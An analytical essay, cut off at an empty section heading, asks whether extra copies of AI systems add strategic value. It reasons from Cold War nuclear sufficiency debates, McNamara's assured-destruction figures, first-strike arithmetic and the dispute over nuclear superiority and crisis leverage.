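# Does More AI Add Strategic Advantage When Copies Are Cheap?

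## The question and the ideas it rests on

Nuclear strategists have long argued that once a state's nuclear force could survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's society, more warheads add little or nothing to the state's security. AI may have a similar limit. A trained AI system is a computer file that whoever holds it can copy almost for free, so a government that already runs a great deal of AI might gain nothing over its rivals by running more.

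Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Copies of an AI system are cheap.
2. The goals that the copies serve saturate: past some point, more copies change the outcome hardly at all.
3. Rivals can copy too, so nobody keeps an advantage for long.
4. No surplus of AI, however large, lets its owner disarm a rival.

If all four hold, more AI has no strategic value. Strategic value here is how much adding to a capability changes a state's security, its leverage over rivals or its control of events. Extra AI could still be a good commercial investment.

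Each premise supports a different part of the argument. Saturation means only that there is a point at which a state has enough AI, and a state might be far short of it. Cheap copies bring that point within reach. A state that has all the AI it can use for its own purposes may still want more than its neighbour has, but the premise about rivals removes most of the reason to want more. The premise about disarmament rules out a remaining exception, a surplus that would let one state destroy another's means of retaliation. Such a surplus would be worth having even if it lasted a month and served no other purpose.

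Copying also means different things for an owner and a rival. An owner copies its own system by duplicating a file, which costs almost nothing. A rival has to steal the file, train its own model on the stronger model's outputs (researchers call this distillation), or build an equal from scratch, all of which cost more. Evidence that owners can copy cheaply therefore doesn't show that rivals can.

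### Deterrence and the idea of enough

Deterrence preserves the status quo by threatening a penalty that outweighs what an opponent would gain by acting. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts it with compellence, which aims to change behaviour that an opponent has already begun. A force that can easily deter an invasion may do little to get an invader to leave.

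Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate, such as missile submarines hidden at sea. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) says that in the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other to destroy it if it attacked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates this condition, mutual assured destruction, from the late 1950s. It adds that military planners have long considered escaping this condition through counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.

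Sufficiency is the doctrine that a survivable force able to do unacceptable damage is enough, whatever the rival has. Suppose a state judges that 200 warheads landing on a rival's cities would deter any attack. It owns 500 and expects 300 to survive the worst first strike. It has enough, and another 500 would add nothing. The size of the rival's arsenal enters this calculation in only one way: if a build-up on the other side cut the expected survivors from 300 to 100, the state would have to build more or hide better what it has. Sufficiency is thus a claim about survivors and says little about stockpiles. (In the 1960s US officials put figures on the damage required, under the name of assured destruction.)

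Believers in superiority, by contrast, hold that a larger or better arsenal than the rival's gives an advantage in crises or in war. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, offered the best-known picture of why it might not. Kluth recalls in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that in 1953 Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. On this comparison, extra weapons would do little for either country.

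States that deter each other with nuclear weapons still compete. Sam Winter-Levy, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, describes what he calls the conventional view of theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. Between nuclear-armed states, the side with more weapons or a stronger economy has less of an edge than it otherwise would, and the "balance of nerves", or which side has more resolve, counts for more. Coercion and even war remain possible. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* discusses a related idea from the strategist Glenn Snyder, usually taken to mean that mutual nuclear deterrence does not prevent fighting at lower levels. Extra tanks or aircraft can therefore matter a good deal between two states that gain nothing from extra warheads, and the same could be true of extra AI.

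### What "more AI" can mean

A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can duplicate them at almost no cost. In this report, a "copy" is one running instance of a model. Two copies of the same model have the same abilities but can work on different tasks at the same time. Running a model is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning chips and the electricity to power them. Each running copy therefore ties up hardware for as long as it works, and how much that costs is a separate question from the cost of duplicating the weights.

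"More AI" can mean more copies, better models or more compute. Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to translate intercepted messages, and 1,000 copies finish each day's messages by evening. Another 1,000 copies would add almost nothing, because the work would be done by midday and all the copies would then sit idle. A better model would add a lot if it could make sense of coded messages that the present model cannot read, however many copies the agency runs. The value of more compute depends on how the agency uses it. Translation doesn't require the additional chips, but the agency could use them to train the better model.

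These senses are easy to confuse. The premise that more AI is cheap, if true, applies only to copies, since duplicating a file doesn't produce a better model or a new data centre. Even if extra copies are worthless, it doesn't follow that a government can stop buying chips.

The answer also depends on what a state hopes to gain. One possible goal is sheer damage or output. If an attack by copies of an AI system brings down a power grid, using twice as many copies will not bring it down further.

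Leverage, the ability to make a rival act or refrain from acting, works differently. Suppose two states can each black out the other's power grid. Doubling the number of attacking copies would not improve either state's bargaining position, because both already fear a blackout and the state more willing to endure one will tend to prevail. But if one state used additional AI to protect its own grid, it could threaten the other without fearing retaliation, and its leverage would grow.

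Control is the ability to decide what happens, whatever the rival wants. Suppose the rival hides ten missile submarines and a state uses AI to look for them. If the state wants to limit the damage of a war, each submarine it finds helps. But if it wants control, finding nine gains it very little, because the tenth can still destroy its cities. Nearly all the gain comes from finding the last one.

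### Three shapes of return

These examples follow different curves. For each curve, the table gives an invented case showing how much strategic value a state gets as its quantity of AI grows.

| Units of AI | Flat after 100 units | Diminishing but never flat | Flat until 500 units, then a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 400 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 800 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The saturation premise requires a curve that goes flat. The translation agency and the state with 300 surviving warheads both have curves like this.

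In the column for diminishing returns, every doubling adds the same amount of value. For quantities of 100 units or more, the value is 1 + log₂(q/100), where q is the number of units. Going from 100 to 200 units adds one point of value, and so does going from 400 to 800, but the later step takes four times as many units, so each added unit contributes a quarter as much. For AI, diminishing returns differ greatly from saturation because copies are assumed to be cheap, though people often treat the first as a milder version of the second. A sensible buyer keeps buying until the gain from the next unit falls below its price. If the price is close to zero and the gain never reaches zero, the buyer should keep buying for a very long time. Cheap copies with merely diminishing returns are therefore a reason to buy more AI. The argument that more AI is worthless requires a curve that is flat, or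 so nearly flat that nobody could tell the difference. Some curves that keep rising do become that flat. If each additional 100 units closed half of the remaining distance to a ceiling, less than a thousandth of the distance would be left after 1,000 units.

The jump is hard to predict from experience. A state that had tried 100, 200 and 400 units would conclude that more AI added no advantage, which would be true only until it passed 500 units.

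Expectations of such a jump are common in AI policy. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many leaders of the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, expect scaling laws to continue to hold. A scaling law is the observation that a model's performance improves at a predictable rate as its size, training data and compute increase. If the laws hold, Segal writes, superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field) could arrive within three to five years and transform the strategic landscape, though he also calls it "not a given". Even if performance improves smoothly, strategic value could still jump at some level of performance, much as finding the tenth submarine matters more than finding the ninth. President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", which Kluth quotes, reads most naturally as a belief in such a jump,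 with nearly everything going to whoever reaches that level first.

### The nuclear comparison and its critics

People compared AI with nuclear weapons well before anyone asked whether it saturates. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly look for lessons about superintelligence in the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb), the brief American monopoly that followed and Cold War deterrence theory. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison throughout US policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Industry leaders also draw on nuclear history. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model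 pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic recommends a history of the bomb to his employees, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, when asked how to regulate AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The works deal with the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of Hatz's headings covers whether additional AI ever stops being useful. But the review also collects differences between AI and nuclear technology that bear on the four premises, some supporting them and others weakening them.

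Several of the proposals under review treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium, scarce physical inputs that governments can control. Hatz reports two limits that Sastry and colleagues saw in this parallel: chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former US nuclear war planner urges policymakers to draw on the full range of nuclear policy, but grants that people can copy weights and that AI "has no plutonium". The planner therefore recommends that governments concentrate on chips, training clusters and prohibited missions. Copyable weights support the argument that additional AI is strategically worthless, because they make it more plausible that rivals catch up, but scarce chips weaken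 it by making it less plausible that running copies is cheap.

The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology seems to weaken the argument more. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI differs so much from nuclear technology in this respect that policy based on the analogy is conceptually flawed. A warhead has no other use once there are no targets left to hit, whereas an AI copy with no messages left to translate can write software, design a drone or look for weaknesses in a rival's networks. Extra copies may eventually stop helping with each of these tasks, but nobody has a full list of such tasks, and the copies would become worthless only if a state ran out of all of them.

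Gibbons accepts that the comparison rightly draws attention to individuals with enormous responsibility, such as an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, or the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model. Unlike a warhead, which does its damage directly, a released model does harm later, through the people who misuse it. Releasing the weights would also give rivals the capability, something no nuclear power has done with its arsenal. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that equating AI threats with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous episodes of the arms race. That criticism applies to anyone who assumes, without evidence, that AI has a threshold.

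Hatz replies to the critics that much of the literature never depended on nuclear weapons and AI being alike. Writers also use nuclear history for its concepts, for warnings about what failed, and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. The reply works for saturation, since one can ask how much the next unit adds for both warheads and AI and get different answers. It works less well for anyone who hopes that rivals will recognise when they have enough and agree to stop. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be.

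Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, an essay distributed by Real Clear Wire, argues that only control "of the continuum", not a balance of power, will bring a plateau. According to the summary of the essay in Watts Up With That?'s *Infinite Friction* (2026), this plateau is one of "strategic stability", a settled relation between rivals. That is different from a plateau in returns. Rivals could go on distrusting and provoking each other after additional AI had stopped bringing returns, so Moratto could be right about the politics even if extra copies were worthless. Rivals could also keep a stable balance while additional AI still brought returns, provided each matched what the other added.

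## How quickly extra warheads stop adding destruction

In the 1960s the Pentagon tried to calculate where the returns on nuclear weapons level off. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted a force that could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. He called this assured destruction, and it required being able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry in retaliation. Two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, published the supporting calculation in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, and an *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian summarises it.

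The calculation uses delivered one-megaton warheads, each with the power of a million tons of TNT. A hundred of these would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. McNamara's January 1968 statement to Congress extends the same calculation to 1,600 warheads.

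| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

Subtracting one row from another gives the gain from each doubling.

| Doubling | Added deaths (millions) | Added share of population | Added share of industry | Deaths per added warhead |
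|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 15 | 6 points | 13 points | 150,000 |
| 200 to 400 | 22 | 9 points | 4 points | 110,000 |
| 400 to 800 | 22 | 9 points | 1 point | 55,000 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 20 | 8 points | 0 points | 25,000 |

Industrial damage saturates, rising by only one percentage point between 400 warheads and 1,600. Deaths keep rising throughout the table, and the same increase in warheads adds 42 million. Each added warhead kills fewer people than the one before, but every doubling after the first still adds about 20 million deaths.

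Enthoven and Smith concluded that returns above 200 warheads diminish sharply compared with the expense. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which covers forces for 1968 to 1972, puts the cost of deploying a new type of land-based missile at $15 million apiece, before development costs. At that price, a shrinking gain is reason enough to stop buying. If warheads cost almost nothing, the only reason to stop would be that further deaths add nothing to deterrence.

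### Why the curve bends

Leitenberg (2026), in a Soviet-era paper that only recently went online, points out that cities and infrastructure hardly move, so the set of targets is roughly constant. Without active defences, the result therefore depends on the attacker's arsenal. The calculation counts the largest cities first, so each later warhead has to go to a smaller city or to what remains of one already hit.

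In an invented country, the largest city has 6 million people, the second 3 million, the third 2 million, and the nth 6/n million. For simplicity, each warhead kills everyone in one city, and the largest cities are hit first. The first ten warheads then kill 17.6 million people. The next ten kill about 4 million, as do the 20 after those and the 40 after those. Each doubling adds about the same number of deaths, much as in the Pentagon's table after its first doubling. Industrial destruction levels off sooner, presumably because factories are concentrated in fewer places than people are.

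The diminishing returns therefore apply to warheads that reach a fixed set of targets. If defences shot down half of all incoming warheads, a state would have to launch 800 to land 400, so the second 400 would not be surplus. In his memorandum to Johnson, McNamara considered the possibility of a very extensive Soviet missile defence and recommended new submarine missiles, as well as devices to help land-based missiles get through, so that enough warheads would still arrive. The table also leaves out weapons that an enemy destroys before launch. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a 1959 critique of small deterrent forces, argued that even large numbers of hardened missiles would not by themselves guarantee enough destruction in retaliation.

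The targets are also not completely fixed, since people can leave a city. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, cite a Soviet civil defence manual according to which an attack might kill 90 percent of the people in an unprotected large city, but only 5 to 8 percent after an early evacuation. They also cite a newspaper column that reported an estimate by the physicist Eugene Wigner that the United States held no more than five million Russians hostage. According to the column, McNamara replied, "If true, it's not enough." Boylan and his co-authors grant that the Soviet figures may not be impartial. An evacuation would leave the factories in place, so the figures for industrial damage are more reliable than those for deaths.

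Other critics thought the death estimates were too low. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, observe that McNamara's figures appear to neglect radioactive fallout and a ruined economy's effect on survivors. They calculate that blast and fire from the equivalent of about 50 megatons could destroy half the Soviet Union's urban area. The table doesn't count the injured either. One study cited in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* suggested that, on certain assumptions, there might be about as many injured as dead. If these critics are right, the first hundred warheads do an even larger share of the damage, leaving less for additional warheads to destroy.

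### A judgment about what would deter

The table doesn't show how much damage would deter a Soviet leader. Enthoven and Smith described the standard as a "judgment" by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. McNamara also used the word in the January 1968 statement quoted by Boylan and his co-authors, saying that he "would judge" an ability to destroy "say, one-fifth to one-fourth" of the population to be an effective deterrent.

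The standard also changed. Blanton and Burr (2010), editors of a collection of declassified documents, report that the requirement in a December 1964 memorandum was to destroy 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), puts the initial population figure at 25 to 30 percent and says that McNamara later lowered both requirements. By the table, the first hundred warheads already exceed the later industrial requirement, so the population requirement determined how many were needed. Killing 20 percent of the population takes slightly fewer than 200 delivered warheads, and killing 25 percent takes roughly 270, if one interpolates between the rows.

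Even the damage estimates varied between official documents. According to the 1964 memorandum, 400 warheads would kill nearly 30 percent of the population and destroy almost three-quarters of industry. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, McNamara said that 400 would kill over a third of the population and destroy half of industry.

The standard also had a bureaucratic purpose. McNamara had at first favoured sparing cities and aiming at Soviet forces, and the Air Force responded by asking for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. His aide William Kaufmann recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) that McNamara repeatedly asked what the ceiling was. Assured destruction gave him one, and Kaufmann called it "a white lie" and a device "to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily". His account is good evidence that nobody derived the percentages from a study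 of Soviet leaders, but it doesn't count against the curve, which depends on where people and factories were. The curve also made some ceilings easier to defend than others, because nearly all the industrial damage in the table has happened by 400 warheads.

### Estimates of enough, and the arsenals

Several senior officials had arrived at low estimates of how many weapons were enough before McNamara did. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, believed that 232 warheads would destroy the Soviet Union, according to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*. Fewer than 15 Polaris submarines, each with 16 single-warhead missiles, could have carried them, but Burke wanted 45 so that enough missiles would survive an attack. General Maxwell Taylor said in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles would deter the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive's *How Much is Enough* recounts that President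 Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, heard early that year that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, "sufficient to destroy all of Russia", and asked why the country needed anything more.

The United States was already far past that point. An article republished by the history site Bunk reports that its 1960 war plan called for launching 3,423 weapons at 1,043 targets in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. The planners expected 275 million deaths.

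McNamara's figure of 400 is in equivalent megatons. The area that a warhead destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a warhead of Y megatons counts as Y^(2/3) equivalent megatons. A 0.1-megaton warhead therefore destroys about a fifth of the area that a one-megaton warhead does. The 1964 memorandum found that doubling the force from 400 weapons to 800 would bring only marginal benefits. On the 1968 figures, the same doubling would kill another 22 million people, so "marginal" can only describe how much those deaths would add to deterrence. Blanton and Burr note that McNamara drew no policy conclusion from the number in 1964 and may not have thought that 400 was enough by itself. By 1986 he was writing that "five hundred or fewer warheads" would be enough.

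In 1967, when McNamara gave his speech, US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons with an average yield above one megaton, over five times his 400. Feiveson and his co-authors put the whole arsenal at about 30,000 warheads by the mid-1960s. That total exaggerates the excess because it includes thousands of short-range battlefield weapons. But in 1985 the United States had 11,292 warheads on long- and intermediate-range missiles and bombers alone, and the Soviet Union had 11,269.

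Not all official estimates of how many warheads were enough stayed low. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, argued in 1990 for 1,000 warheads, and in 1995 the National Security Council proposed a strategic stockpile of 2,500, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected. Arsenals exceeded the estimates partly because counterforce targeting requires many more weapons to cover many more targets. The Air Force's target list included 645 airfields when the Navy considered 232 missiles enough. Politics also contributed. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number "acceptably large", and that McNamara could not have shown it to be strategically necessary.

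### Finite deterrence

Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel proposed in 1985 that the superpowers cut their arsenals to about a tenth of their size, since extra warheads added so little destruction. Under this policy, called finite deterrence, each side would keep 2,000 warheads: 500 on land-based missiles, 500 on submarine missiles and 1,000 on bombers. They assumed a yield of 100 kilotons per warhead, about eight times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each warhead would count as roughly 0.2 equivalent megatons and the whole force as almost 400, the same as McNamara's figure. That is still about eight times what they estimated it would take to destroy half of Soviet urban area. It would be enough to aim several warheads at every American and Soviet city of more than 50,000 people.

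They argued that the arms race was sustained by attempts to escape a relationship in which each society held the other hostage, and that none of these attempts had come close to succeeding. If both sides stopped trying, most of the reasons for new weapons would disappear. Saturation also made the agreement easier to police, because with forces this large that could survive an attack, one side could secretly double its strategic weapons without significantly changing the other's ability to destroy it.

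Brown had been more worried about cheating in 1977, when he was defense secretary and President Carter asked him about cutting each side to between 200 and 250 missiles and bombers. He replied that at such levels even modest increases could have strategic importance, which would create an "incentive to cheat". He also doubted whether so small a force could meet the assured destruction standard, and warned that China and other countries could match it. The two positions are compatible. By Brookings' calculation, Carter's limit allowed at most 2,000 warheads, so the total could have been the same as in the 1985 proposal. But the 1985 proposal spread its warheads across 1,200 missiles and bombers, and a few hidden launchers matter much less against 1,200 than against 200.

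### Can anyone know the number?

Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, rejects the method behind all these estimates. *How Much is Enough* (Payne, 2010) describes analysts choosing a set of targets, counting the surviving weapons needed to threaten them, and treating the total as the requirement for deterrence. Even when the arithmetic is sound, we learn little from the result, because the method assumes a known link between the number of weapons and an opponent's decision. Payne holds that no such link exists, and that deterrence depends on the opponent's values, determination, stakes and view of the world, and on whether the opponent believes the threat.

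Payne's *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016) collects estimates by advocates of small arsenals of how many weapons are enough for deterrence. These range from "several" to 311 to between 400 and 500. In 1961 Glenn Snyder guessed that the number of cities whose loss would deter the Soviet Union was closer to ten than to two or fifty, but he admitted that no one knew. The spread supports Payne, because a method that measured deterrence should give more consistent results.

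Brown argued in 1969, in a passage that Boylan and his co-authors quote, that how much damage an attacker regards as unacceptable depends on what the attacker stands to gain. To resolve a crisis in Europe, a leader might accept losses that would be unthinkable in quieter times. Payne adds that some leaders have knowingly risked the destruction of their societies for a goal that mattered more to them, and that US officials believed Soviet leaders cared more about their armed forces and political control than about cities.

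The sufficiency school replies that nobody needs the exact number. Bundy wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard any decision that brought a hydrogen bomb down on even one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder". He thought losing ten cities would be worse than anything in history, and that no leader could contemplate losing a hundred. He later called this "existential deterrence", in which the mere possibility of catastrophe deters and the details of the arsenals hardly matter. If he was right, a planner can misjudge the threshold by a factor of ten and still have far more warheads than deterrence requires.

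Payne concedes that both sides are speculating, and argues that prudence favours the larger and more varied force. He is right that the standard was a guess about other people's minds, and Bundy's confidence about "real political leaders" is also a guess. But uncertainty about the threshold is a weak reason to aim more warheads at cities. A leader who would accept losing 76 percent of the country's industry is unlikely to be stopped by the threat of losing 77 percent. Extra deaths might still matter to such a leader, though by Payne's account the leaders who are hardest to deter care least about deaths. His case for a bigger arsenal therefore rests mainly on adding other targets, such as bunkers, command posts and military forces, which the Pentagon's table does not cover.

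## Why some strategists still wanted more warheads

American planners had targets besides cities. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, they gave top priority to destroying the Soviet forces that could deliver nuclear weapons, which they called the Bravo mission. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) reports that the US stockpile grew from about 100 bombs at the end of 1948 to more than 1,000 four years later. Njolstad sorts American policymakers into two schools. The superiority school believed that only a clear lead would deter a hostile and expansionist Soviet Union, while the parity school thought peace depended on leaving both countries equally vulnerable. The superiority school dominated in the 1950s and early 1960s. Parity prevailed for about a decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and from the mid-1970s the superiority school gradually regained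 its influence.

Advocates of larger arsenals made three arguments. A state needs spare weapons because an enemy may destroy many of its weapons before it can launch them. It may also want to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy can launch them, so that fewer warheads fall on its own cities, which strategists call damage limitation. And it may hope that a larger arsenal will make rivals back down in a crisis. Sufficiency already allows for the spares, but damage limitation and crisis leverage challenge it because they give a state reasons to keep building after its own retaliation is secure.

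### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a rival keeps 200 missiles in hardened underground silos, one per silo, and each attacking warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. If warheads succeed or fail independently and n are aimed at each silo, a silo survives with probability 0.2ⁿ, and the expected number of surviving silos is 200 × 0.2ⁿ.

| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Expected surviving silos | Silos destroyed by the latest 200 warheads | Chance that no silo survives |
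|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 160 | practically zero |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 32 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 600 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 20% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 73% |

Additional warheads soon destroy few additional silos. Going from 400 warheads to 800 destroys fewer than eight more, and a state that only wants to limit the damage of a war might not think that worth the money. But the second 400 warheads also raise the chance of destroying every silo from almost nothing to 73 percent, which makes them worth far more than the first 400 to a state that wants to escape retaliation altogether.

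The defender's returns from adding silos can rise too. If the attacker has 400 warheads, about 8 of 200 silos survive, compared with 80 of 400 and 280 of 600, because with 600 silos the attacker has no warheads left for 200 of them. The attacker can respond by expanding to 1,200 warheads, which would cut the 280 survivors to 24. Missiles that carry several warheads make this response cheaper, since one missile with ten accurate warheads can threaten five silos.

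Stronger silos also increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. Leitenberg notes that a missile of moderate accuracy and yield could be quite effective against a silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 300 pounds per square inch, but would probably be useless against one hardened to 2,000. If hardening only halved the kill chance in the example to 0.4, two warheads per silo would leave 72 survivors instead of 8. The attacker would need six per silo to reduce that to about nine.

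All these figures overstate what the attacker could achieve. A shared guidance error would make the third warhead miss along with the first two, so the misses would not be independent. If such errors made a tenth of the silos impossible to hit, about 20 would survive any number of warheads. One warhead's explosion can also wreck the next as it arrives, and if the defender launches on warning, the attacker will hit empty silos. Leitenberg thinks it very likely that most published estimates of the damage a Soviet strike would do to American silos were greatly exaggerated because they ignored problems like these. He considers the success of an American strike on Soviet silos just as uncertain.

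The arithmetic fails against submarines at sea for the more basic reason that the attacker may not know where they are. The 0.8 is the chance of destroying a target whose position is known. If the attacker has a chance f of finding a target and uses n warheads against it, the target survives with probability 1 − f(1 − 0.2ⁿ). When f is zero, this equals 1 however large n is. Suppose the rival also has five submarines at sea, each with 16 missiles, and the attacker cannot find any of them. An attack with 400 warheads leaves 8 missiles in silos and 80 in submarines. An attack with 600 leaves about 82 missiles in all, so the additional 200 warheads hardly reduce the retaliation. Better tracking would help much more. If the attacker could find each submarine half the time and sink every one it found, the expected number of surviving submarine missiles would fall to 40, though the chance of finding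 all five would still be only about 3 percent.

Submarines are also why the United States could tolerate vulnerable silos. In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission, which advised President Reagan on nuclear missiles, argued that the vulnerability of one part of the force mattered little as long as other parts remained invulnerable.

Paul Nitze, a veteran defense official, disagreed. He argued, in Leitenberg's summary, that the Soviet Union could destroy a large portion of America's land-based missiles with a small share of its own warheads and hold the rest in reserve against American cities. The United States would then be afraid to retaliate, and the expectation of this outcome would let the Soviet Union blackmail it without attacking. McGeorge Bundy, Bernard Brodie and others replied that the attack would probably fail, and that no Soviet leader could assume an American president would hold back.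 Nitze's scenario does require a Soviet leader to stake the country's survival on that assumption. Even if the danger was real, putting more missiles in vulnerable silos would have been a poor remedy.

### Can a state lose its second strike?

The example assumed that nobody could find the submarines, but some more recent scholars doubt that this is a safe assumption. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States had achieved, or was about to achieve, nuclear primacy, meaning the ability to destroy a rival's means of retaliation in a first strike. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in the Stimson Center critique *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, point out that Lieber and Press presented this as an observation without endorsing it. Lieber and Press also acknowledged that a rival who feared a first strike might act rashly and bring on the war that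 primacy was meant to prevent.

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green studied how the United States hunted for mobile forces during and after the Cold War. They argued that American intelligence had become much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed. Lieber and Press broadened the argument in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), which defends nuclear competition as rational. On this view, a state that stops competing once it has a second-strike capability may later lose it.

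*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* says these works share the claim that states have constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages and make their rivals' forces less survivable. Lauren Sukin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), quotes Lieber and Press on the superpowers' awareness of what primacy could bring: "neither was willing to risk falling behind."

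This behaviour is good evidence that governments thought an advantage was worth having, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Long and Green's findings are stronger evidence against the idea of a permanently secure force, but they concern f in the formula, not n. Extra warheads were useful against a submarine only after someone had located it, so a state with poor intelligence would have gained little by buying more. For the same reason, AI-aided tracking could matter more to the nuclear balance than any number of new missiles.

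### The theory of crisis leverage

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, argues that nuclear superiority helps a state even in crises that never lead to war. His 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, builds on the idea of brinkmanship, in which neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war but each can take steps that make one more likely. The side willing to run the greater risk prevails unless the crisis ends in nuclear war. Kroenig adds that a state with the superior arsenal will run more risk because it expects to suffer less in such a war.

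Suppose a state gains V if it prevails in a crisis, loses C in a nuclear war, and faces a risk p of war if it stands firm. Giving in gains nothing, so standing firm is better as long as (1 − p)V is greater than pC, or p is less than V/(V + C). If both states value the prize at 1, and war would cost the superior state 50 and the inferior state 100, the superior state will accept a risk of almost 2 percent and the inferior state only about 1 percent. If the risk rises above the inferior state's limit, that state gives in first.

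The result is sensitive to both the value each state places on the prize and the amount it would lose in a war. An inferior state that cares three times as much about the prize will accept a risk of almost 3 percent and prevail. If the two states would lose 95 and 100 in a war, the highest risks they will accept are 1.04 and 0.99 percent, and no government could detect that difference.

Much of the dispute is therefore over how much C can differ between two states that can both retaliate. Kroenig holds that the expected cost of nuclear war varies meaningfully, and doubts that such a war ever meant Armageddon. Robert Jervis had argued the opposite in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979–80) and two later books. In his theory of the nuclear revolution, once both sides have a second-strike capability, the balance of forces no longer decides political outcomes. Rational states would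 then have no reason to care which of them had more weapons.

Charles Glaser sided with Jervis in a roundtable on Kroenig's book held by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security. Preble and Ruiz quote him as writing that after tens of nuclear detonations on major cities, the differences implied by the size of the attacks "are likely to be illusory". The Pentagon's old damage curve supports his argument better for industrial damage, which stopped rising, than for deaths, which kept rising.

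Some of the other objections are less convincing. Preble and Ruiz say Kroenig contradicts himself by favouring aiming at enemy weapons while measuring the harm from war in deaths. These positions are consistent if destroying the enemy's missiles saves one's own cities, which is the purpose of damage limitation. Preble and Ruiz also adopt the political scientist Todd Sechser's objection that if arsenals determine resolve and both sides know the balance, the weaker side should concede at once and no crisis should occur. That objection works against a theory in which only arsenals matter. In the version above, crises can still occur because a state may know its rival's arsenal without knowing how much the rival wants the prize.

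### What the statistics can and cannot show

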